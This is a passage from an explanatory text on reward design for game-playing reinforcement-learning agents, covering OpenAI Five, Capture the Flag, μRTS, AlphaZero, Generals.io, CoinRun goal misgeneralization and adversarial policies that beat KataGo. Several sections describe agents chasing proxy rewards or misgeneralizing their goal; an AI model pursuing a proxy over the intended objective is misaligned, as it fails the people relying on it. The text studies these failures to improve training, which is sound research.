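The sacrifice increases the reward of the hero who makes it only if τ is above 0.5. Berner and colleagues wanted τ to end at 1, because a Dota 2 team wins or loses together, but they started it at 0.3 and raised it during training. In small experiments, agents with τ at 0 learned fastest at first, and those with τ at 0.5 reached intermediate levels soonest. The experiments didn't run long enough to test whether 1 is best for strong agents. In these experiments, the best reward for learning differed from the true objective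 and moved towards it as the agents improved.

The rewards also caused at least one bad habit. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one of the map's three lanes and fought any enemies they met there. This earned more reward in the short term, but the team lost the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI's team assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from a hero's reward for every second it spent in the wrong lane. A later experiment showed that this had made little difference, so the agents might have dropped the habit anyway.

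Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but point out that its guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a hero that loses gold keeps the reward it earned for collecting it. The guarantee does hold in some simpler games. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, used potential-based rewards in a one-on-one game of capture the flag for simulated marine vehicles. They report that their player learned faster and scored higher than without shaping.

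OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, so its rewards didn't prevent it from learning to win. But OpenAI's team didn't compare its reward weights with other sets, so we can't tell how good they were or how much worse ones would have hurt its play.

In a small experiment, the team rewarded only the result and used a horizon of one hour instead of three minutes. Even without intermediate rewards, the agent got past the beginner's stage and learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, which surprised the researchers. But it needed far more training than an agent with the full set of rewards, and seemed to play the opening less well.

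### Rewards that evolve by winning: Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let the results of games determine the weights of intermediate rewards, whereas OpenAI's team had to guess how much a tower is worth. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams, usually of two players each, try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it to their own. Players can *tag* opponents to send them back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

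Each agent made 4,500 decisions per game. An agent that received only +1, 0 or −1 at the end learned nothing. Quake has its own points system, which gives a player 6 points for capturing the flag, 1 for picking it up and 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying it, among other things. Jaderberg and colleagues used 13 such events but gave every agent its own reward for each one. Training then ran in two loops:

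- In the inner loop, each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted sum of its own rewards.
- In the outer loop, a population of 30 agents competed. The training program regularly compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning, with a threshold of 70%. A losing agent copied the better one's network, rewards and training settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down.

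Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up the flag and another gets 3. If the second agent repeatedly grabs the flag and loses it, it will collect more reward than the first but win fewer games. The outer loop does not count these rewards, so it will tend to replace the second agent with a copy of the first. It might then change the copy's reward for picking up the flag to 0.8 or 1.2.

The designers still supplied some knowledge of the game by choosing the 13 events and deciding which were good and which were bad. The program drew only the initial sizes of the rewards at random, between 0.1 and 10. Since each later change multiplied a reward by 0.8 or 1.2, evolution could make a reward tiny but couldn't turn it into a penalty. The outer loop used one signal per match, whether the team won, but the inner loop also used the game's points. DeepMind, where the researchers worked, describes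 the agents as learning only from the first signal.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues trained several simpler versions. The most useful comparison is between two populations of 30 that differed only in their rewards. One used Quake's default points and the other evolved its own. The researchers tested both on *fetch*, a version of the game without opponents, in which two copies of an agent capture as many flags as they can on an unfamiliar map. None of the agents in this table had trained on fetch:

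| Agent | Average flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, default points | 9 |
| Population, default points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Full agent, which also had a more elaborate memory | 37 |

Evolving the rewards raised the number of flags from 14 to 23. Fetch measures navigation and cooperation rather than winning, but in real matches a pair of full agents also captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players.

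The evolved rewards changed during training, as we would expect from the idea of an optimal reward for a limited agent. Early on, the agents had a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. A beginner must first learn that flags matter, and once it collects them reliably, it gains more from learning to defend.

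This method takes a lot of compute. The 30 agents trained for about 450,000 games, with 1,920 processes playing matches in parallel. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the outer loop as greedy because it favours whatever wins now. It may discard a reward that slows an agent down at first but would make it stronger later.

Selection also corrects only weaknesses that lose games within the population. Two professional game testers studied the agents' favourite routes on one complex map, planned around them, and after six hours could beat the agents consistently. When every game used a new map, the testers won only 25% of games. No agent in the population had studied its opponents' habits in this way, so selection had put little pressure on the agents to vary their routes.

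### Temporary guidance in μRTS

A team that can't train 30 agents can use an intermediate reward early in training and then remove it. Huang and Ontañón did this in μRTS, where intermediate rewards alone had produced an agent that was slow to win. Their method, *action guidance*, simultaneously trains an auxiliary agent on the intermediate rewards and a main agent on only the game's result.

The auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the moves at first, but its share later falls, in most versions to zero. Both agents learn from the same games, with a correction for moves that they would have been unlikely to choose themselves. The main agent therefore learns from wins that it couldn't have achieved alone, but never receives a reward for building workers or soldiers.

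Huang and Ontañón tried three schedules. The long one kept the share at 95% for 2 million time steps, then reduced it to zero over 7 million. The short one kept it at 95% for 0.8 million steps, then reduced it to zero over 1 million. In the third, the share fell to 50% over 2 million steps and stayed there. They also tried skipping the main agent's updates for batches of play without any reward, because too many of these batches seemed to make the agent settle on a poor policy early.

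The opponent in the hardest task moved at random, but attacked, harvested and returned resources more often than it did anything else. The table shows the average result over ten training runs, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1:

| Training | All batches | Empty batches skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | −0.07 ± 0.03 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Intermediate rewards only | 0.08 ± 0.17 | not tried |
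| Guidance, long schedule | 0.11 ± 0.35 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, share kept at 50% | 0.40 ± 0.37 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |
| Guidance, short schedule | −0.06 ± 0.04 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |

The best version scored 0.52, compared with 0.08 for intermediate rewards alone. If the spreads are standard deviations across the ten runs, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But 0.52 is the highest score among six guided versions, so a repeat would probably score lower. Without skipping, the same schedule produced almost no gain. Neither version with the short schedule did better than training on the result alone.

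The spread also matters to anyone using the method, because with an average of 0.52 and a spread of 0.35, some runs must have produced much weaker agents than others, all against a nearly random opponent.

In an easier task, the goal was to build as many combat units as possible. Agents with intermediate rewards first harvested everything on the map, since each harvest gave an immediate reward of 1, and only then built soldiers. After the short schedule with skipping, the main agent learned to harvest and build at the same time. In the games that Huang and Ontañón illustrate, it had three combat units by step 890, while the agent with intermediate rewards did not have three until step 1,410. The long schedule worked less well, because the main agent kept the auxiliary agent's habit of harvesting first.

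The main agent won't have learned to win if the guidance ends too soon, but if it goes on too long, the agent may keep habits it learned from the proxy, even though it never received the proxy reward. The right length is hard to choose in advance because it differed even between two tasks in the same small game.

A year later, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) returned to ordinary intermediate rewards in *Gym-μRTS*. They gave their agent 10 for a win, −10 for a loss, 4 for each combat unit, and 1 for each worker, harvest or attack, choosing these numbers by hand "with very little tuning". They acknowledge that an agent can get more reward from other useful behaviour than from winning, since three combat units are worth 12. They avoided making the reward for winning much larger because very large rewards are said to make learning worse.

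Even so, their best agent beat every competition program they tested it against, on a single map, after about 60 hours of training on one computer. Several features of the training may have helped. The agent practised against the winner of the 2020 μRTS competition, so an agent that neglected the fight would probably have lost its base and its income. Games ended after 2,000 time steps, which limited how much reward the agent could collect by delaying. Huang and colleagues also trained each version four times and kept the run with the best game results, not the one with the most reward. They didn't test these features separately, so we can't tell which mattered.

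### Staying close to known play

A proxy usually correlates with winning in the kind of play where people first noticed the correlation. A designer can therefore reward the proxy but penalise the agent for moving far from a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates competent human players. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking and a way to reduce it.

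The earlier example of a chess agent that exposes its king shows how a penalty of this kind can work. The agent can capture at most y = 4 + x/4 points of material, where x is its king's exposure above the usual level, and the true objective is 2y − x. Suppose the reference policy captures 3 points with the usual exposure, so it scores 6 on the true objective. The agent now maximises

y − λ × (squared distance from the reference policy)

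where λ sets the strength of the penalty. These are the best policies for four values of λ:

| Penalty λ | King exposure x | Captures y | True objective 2y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.25 | 6.5 |

Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the agent captures more pieces than that policy but wins no more often. A moderate penalty lets it make captures that don't weaken its position and stops it from exposing its king to make one more. A heavy penalty keeps it so close to the reference policy that it learns very little. Early stopping also keeps the agent from moving too far from the reference policy, but it does so by ending training, whereas the penalty changes which policy is best.

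No value of λ leads to the best possible policy, which scores 10, because the proxy still gives the agent no reason to protect its king.

The reference policy also has to play well enough to be worth staying near. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar had a suitable policy because it started from recorded human games. OpenAI Five learned without human games, and its final version differed from human players in useful ways. It moved heroes around the map more often and attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking. A strict penalty for departing from human play would have discouraged both habits.

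Examples of known play can still keep an agent from pursuing a faulty reward, as extra training on human games did for the Minecraft agent. The human games were only a starting point, and the agent could move away from them later.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What the designer needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set by hand | Knowledge of which events lead to wins | The agent may earn more from those events than from winning |
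| Selection by wins | Many agents, many games and a list of events | Selection may drop rewards that would help later |
| Temporary guidance | A schedule for withdrawing the guidance | Too little teaches nothing, and too much leaves bad habits |
| Penalty for departing from known play | A good reference policy and a suitable penalty | The agent may miss better but unfamiliar play |

OpenAI Five, the strongest agent, used weights set by hand, but it also had far more computing power than the μRTS agents, and nobody has trained it with other weights at the same scale. Capture the Flag provides better evidence about the effect of rewards, because two of its populations differed only in their rewards. The μRTS comparison is similarly direct, but its results varied widely from run to run.

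The choice between setting reward weights by hand and evolving them will often depend on how much compute is available. Setting them by hand requires only one training run, and rough weights may be enough if the game has a time limit and a strong opponent to practise against. Evolving them makes more sense when nobody knows how much each event is worth, or when the best weights are likely to change as the agent improves.

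Developers can use test matches to pick the best of several sets of reward weights, guidance schedules or penalties, just as they can to pick the best of an agent's saved copies. This takes more than one training run, but not a population of 30 agents. The test opponents need to be varied, or the chosen agent may only be good at beating them.

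## Training on the result of the game alone

A designer who rewards only the result has no reward weights to set, evolve or withdraw. But the agent gets much less information to learn from, and OpenAI's small Dota 2 experiment suggests that learning can then take far longer. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with only the result as reward and became stronger than the best earlier programs. Comparing two Generals.io agents, one trained with shaping and one without, gives a closer look at what an extra reward adds.

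### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and a neural network whose weights are random. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns. The network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result z (+1, 0 or −1). Training then repeats three steps:

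1. The program plays against itself. It chooses each move with a Monte Carlo tree search, which favours moves that have a high p, a high average value and few visits so far. The search scores new positions with v instead of playing simulated games to the end.
2. For each position, the program records the share π of the search's visits that went to each move. When the game ends, it also records z.
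3. It adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the third step minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the moves. Over many games, the first term is smallest when v equals the average result. Captured pieces don't appear anywhere in the formula.

The second term lets search improve the policy. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 5%. A search of 800 simulations tries it a few times, reaches positions with high values, and keeps returning to it until it has 480 of the visits. Its share π is 60%, so training raises p towards 60%, and later searches will examine similar sacrifices sooner.

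AlphaZero's search can favor positions that its value estimate v overrates, just as minimax does with a material count. But if AlphaZero plays into an overrated position and loses, training on the result lowers v for similar positions, whereas a hand-written evaluation makes the same mistake in the next game.

Some of AlphaZero's training results came from resignations rather than from finished games. In the version that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the program played 80% of its training games under a rule that it resigned once its expected score, as estimated by v, was 5% or less. If the network wrongly evaluated a drawn fortress as lost, resigning would record a loss and reinforce the error. The program played the other 20% of games to the end, which gave it a chance to reach the draw.

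Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate AlphaZero's training games. AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it searched only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish's evaluation was still hand-written then and included material. The match compared two entire programs on different hardware, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's lead came from learning from results.

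### Material inside the network

McGrath and colleagues looked for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took 100,000 positions from human games and used Stockfish 8 to score each one for material, king safety, mobility, threats and two other features. Then they looked for the weights w that best predicted AlphaZero's value from these scores c:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1, and b is a constant. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points over a million training steps.

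Material was the first feature to predict the network's value estimate, from about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the estimate from piece counts alone, the weights approached the conventional piece values, much as they had in Beal and Smith's experiments.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached similar conclusions from the games. McGrath and colleagues had successive versions play each other and gave him 100 random games from each pairing. He described the differences before seeing any of the measurements:

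| Versions, by training steps | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | The earlier version misjudges material in complicated positions and loses pieces in exchanges |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | The earlier version underestimates attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimates its own attacks |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | The later version judges attacks much better, so it can sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material |

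AlphaZero therefore seems to have learned that material matters and then learned some of the exceptions. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study involving four of the world's top grandmasters, found that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than human players do. Similarly, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, rediscovered the standard human corner sequences during 40 days of training and later replaced some of them with its own.

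These measurements show that material correlates with the network's output, but McGrath and colleagues warn that the network might compute something else that usually accompanies material. Researchers would have to alter the relevant part of the network and see what changes to find out whether it uses material itself. This is difficult to do without making the later layers produce nonsense.

### A predictor of winning and a reward for material

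A program that has learned from game results to value a rook can still make the same mistakes as a program rewarded for capturing one, but further training on results can correct them. Suppose AlphaZero values a type of position at +0.6 when it has won a rook but left its king exposed. It plays ten games from such positions, winning one and losing nine. The average result is −0.8, so training pushes the value down towards −0.8, and the search begins to avoid the capture.

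An agent that earns 0.5 for capturing the rook receives that reward in all ten games. The losses reduce its return but not the reward for the capture. If the designer has set that reward too high, more training makes the agent better at capturing rooks.

Potential-based shaping with the correction at the end of the game is closer to the predictor, because it acts as a first guess that the agent can correct using game results.

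However, game results correct the program's value estimates only for positions it reaches in training or positions the network treats as similar. If the program never plays a losing capture, and never meets an opponent who can punish it, no result will correct its estimate of that capture.

### A Generals.io agent with shaping

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent for two-player Generals.io. It first spent three hours learning to predict human moves in 16,320 games, each with at least one highly rated player. It then played against recent versions of itself for 36 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU.

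During self-play it received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, together with potential-based rewards. The potential was

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

where each term compares the two players' totals on a logarithmic scale:

log(agent's total / opponent's total) / log(maximum ratio)

If the maximum ratio were 4, an agent with 60 cells against 30 would score log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 for land, and its opponent would score −0.5. Because the scale depends on ratios, a lead of 20 cells to 10 counts as much as a lead of 200 to 100.

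Straka and Schmid compared four agents, adding one component at a time and playing 2,000 games between each pair. The table gives three agents' win rates against two of the opponents.

| Agent | Against imitation alone | Against unshaped self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then unshaped self-play | 68.8% | – |
| The same with shaping | 73.6% | 71.9% |
| The same with shaping and a population of opponents | 73.6% | 78.4% |

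The unshaped agent spent most of its time gathering an army and launching attacks that experienced players could fend off. The shaped agent built up its land and army and took fewer unnecessary risks. The intermediate reward made the agent less reckless here, contrary to the usual worry about rewards for material.

The 71.9% corresponds to a lead of about 163 Elo points, but the general improvement is probably smaller. Against the agent trained only by imitation, the shaped agent did just five percentage points better than the unshaped one, a difference of about 40 Elo points. Shaping may have been especially useful against an opponent that attacked too much. Some of the gap could also be luck in training, since there was only one agent of each kind.

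The unshaped agent was rewarded only for winning, so a wrong reward can't explain its style. It had learned to beat its own recent versions, and a style that beats them may fail against a patient human.

The strongest agent, which played as zero v3, reached the top 25 on the public ladder for two-player games. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the best hand-written program. The agent occasionally kept capturing castles while under attack. Straka and Schmid describe this as one of several ways it got stuck in a single kind of activity, though it looks like an agent pursuing its proxy, because castles had the largest weight in the potential.

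### A Generals.io agent without shaping

Straka and colleagues trained their 2026 agent without human games or shaping. The winner received +1 and the loser −1, with no discounting, and games averaged about 730 turns. If a game reached 2,048 turns, both players received 0.

In a real game the two generals are at least 17 steps apart, so an untrained agent rarely captures one and has almost no wins to learn from. An agent might also learn only to survive until the time limit, like the StarCraft II agent that lifted its buildings out of reach. To give the agent early wins, Straka and colleagues used a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks. The generals started 2 to 6 steps apart, then 4 to 8, 6 to 13, 11 to 17, and finally 17 to 28. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that made random moves.

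When the generals start only a few steps apart, even a clumsy agent wins some games and can learn which moves led to those wins. The curriculum is still help from the designer, but it changes the starting position, not the reward. Its last stage uses the distances of the real game, so an agent that relies on a habit that works only at close range will start to lose games.

The network also received both players' land and army totals as inputs, two of the three quantities that Straka and Schmid had used for shaping. Here the totals were evidence about who was winning, and the agent had to learn from the results of games how much they mattered.

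The final agent trained for seven days on four H200 chips. Straka and colleagues then entered it on the public ladder for two months:

- It was first in all ten weekly standings.
- It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%.
- Including some later games, it beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.
- It won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, and a connection failure caused the loss.

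An agent can therefore reach superhuman strength in this game without a reward for land, armies or castles. But the 22 wins are not evidence that shaping had held zero v3 back, because the newer agent also had a different network, a much faster simulator, and 672 hours of chip time, compared with 39 for the older one.

### Speed and final strength

To isolate the effect of shaping, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents, four with shaping and four without. They used smaller boards and one H200 for each agent. Each shaped agent had an unshaped counterpart with the same *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. The potential counted land and armies but not castles, and it was zero at the end of the game, so shaping did not change the best policy. Increasing a land lead beyond 30% or an army lead beyond 60% earned nothing extra.

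| Training time | Average lead of the shaped agents | Share of direct games they won |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | about 150 Elo points | 75% |
| 48 hours | about 90 Elo points | 65% |

The shaped agents were slightly behind for about the first seven hours, possibly because the early stages of the curriculum put the generals so close together that land hardly mattered. After about 12 hours, every shaped agent was ahead of its partner, so shaping sped up the middle part of training.

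The average lead at 48 hours, 93 points with a standard error of about 55, is harder to interpret because the pairs varied so much. The shaped agent led by 219 and 152 points in two of the four pairs, and the agents were practically level in the other two. Four pairs are too few to tell how often an unshaped agent catches up by then.

Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to shrink further with more training. This is plausible, because both rewards have the same best policy, but their experiment stopped too early to test it. The full-size agent trained on roughly ten times as much play as these eight, and nobody has trained a shaped agent for that long. Shaping wasn't necessary for superhuman play, but we don't know whether a shaped agent with the same resources would have ended up stronger or reached the same strength in fewer days.

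Another change to the training saved about as much time as shaping. In a separate experiment with 20 runs, Straka and colleagues trained agents only on the moves whose outcomes differed most from the network's predictions. After 24 hours, these agents were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of agents trained on every move. Shaping is therefore one of several ways for a team with limited computing power to speed up learning, and it requires more knowledge of the game than selecting moves in this way.

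### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Rewarding only the true objective doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

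The program generated a large variety of levels, but in training it always put the coin at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

During training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned exactly the same reward, and the agent learned "go right", the simpler rule. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent scored poorly even though its reward was well chosen, unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had scored very well on a badly chosen reward.

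Two further tests looked at what the agent had learned:

- Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no clear difference, but the estimates were much higher near the end of the level.
- They replaced the wall at the end with one that the agent could pass through. The value function gave its highest estimate just before the wall, yet the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times.

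The policy and the value function were trained together on the same reward but learned different proxies. The policy favoured moving right, while the value function favoured being next to the wall.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way to the end. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive, rather than from trying to get the coin.

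Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is closer to collecting material. An agent in a maze with keys and chests was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. The test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent had learned to treat keys as a goal, and it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

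More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in the maze experiments, an agent that had learned to head for one corner needed a much wider spread of goal positions before it stopped relying on the location.

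Chess self-play provides some of this variety. Some games include winning queen sacrifices and losing captures, where "win material" and "win the game" favor different moves. This may be why AlphaZero's later versions learned exceptions that the earlier ones had missed. In CoinRun, the designer has to think of moving the coin, whereas chess self-play rewards an opponent for winning by exploiting an exception.

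### Attacks on KataGo

Self-play can still leave major weaknesses, even in a program that beats every human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

The attacker beat KataGo without playing Go well. It let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo's value network treated the ring as safe and kept predicting a win until it was too late to save the stones. Losing that many stones usually decides the game. More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it, because the search relied on the same mistaken value estimates.

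People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it from the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

KataGo's small reward for points is unlikely to be the cause, because the attack also worked, though much less often, against Leela Zero, a Go program that copied AlphaGo Zero's method of learning from wins and losses alone. More likely, programs playing against themselves rarely build and attack such rings, so game results seldom correct the value network's mistake, whereas the attacker had a reason to look for these positions.

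KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers, and the other replaced its network with a vision transformer, a design originally developed for images. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the version trained on ring positions, 81% against the version repeatedly trained against attackers and 78% against the vision transformer. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring.
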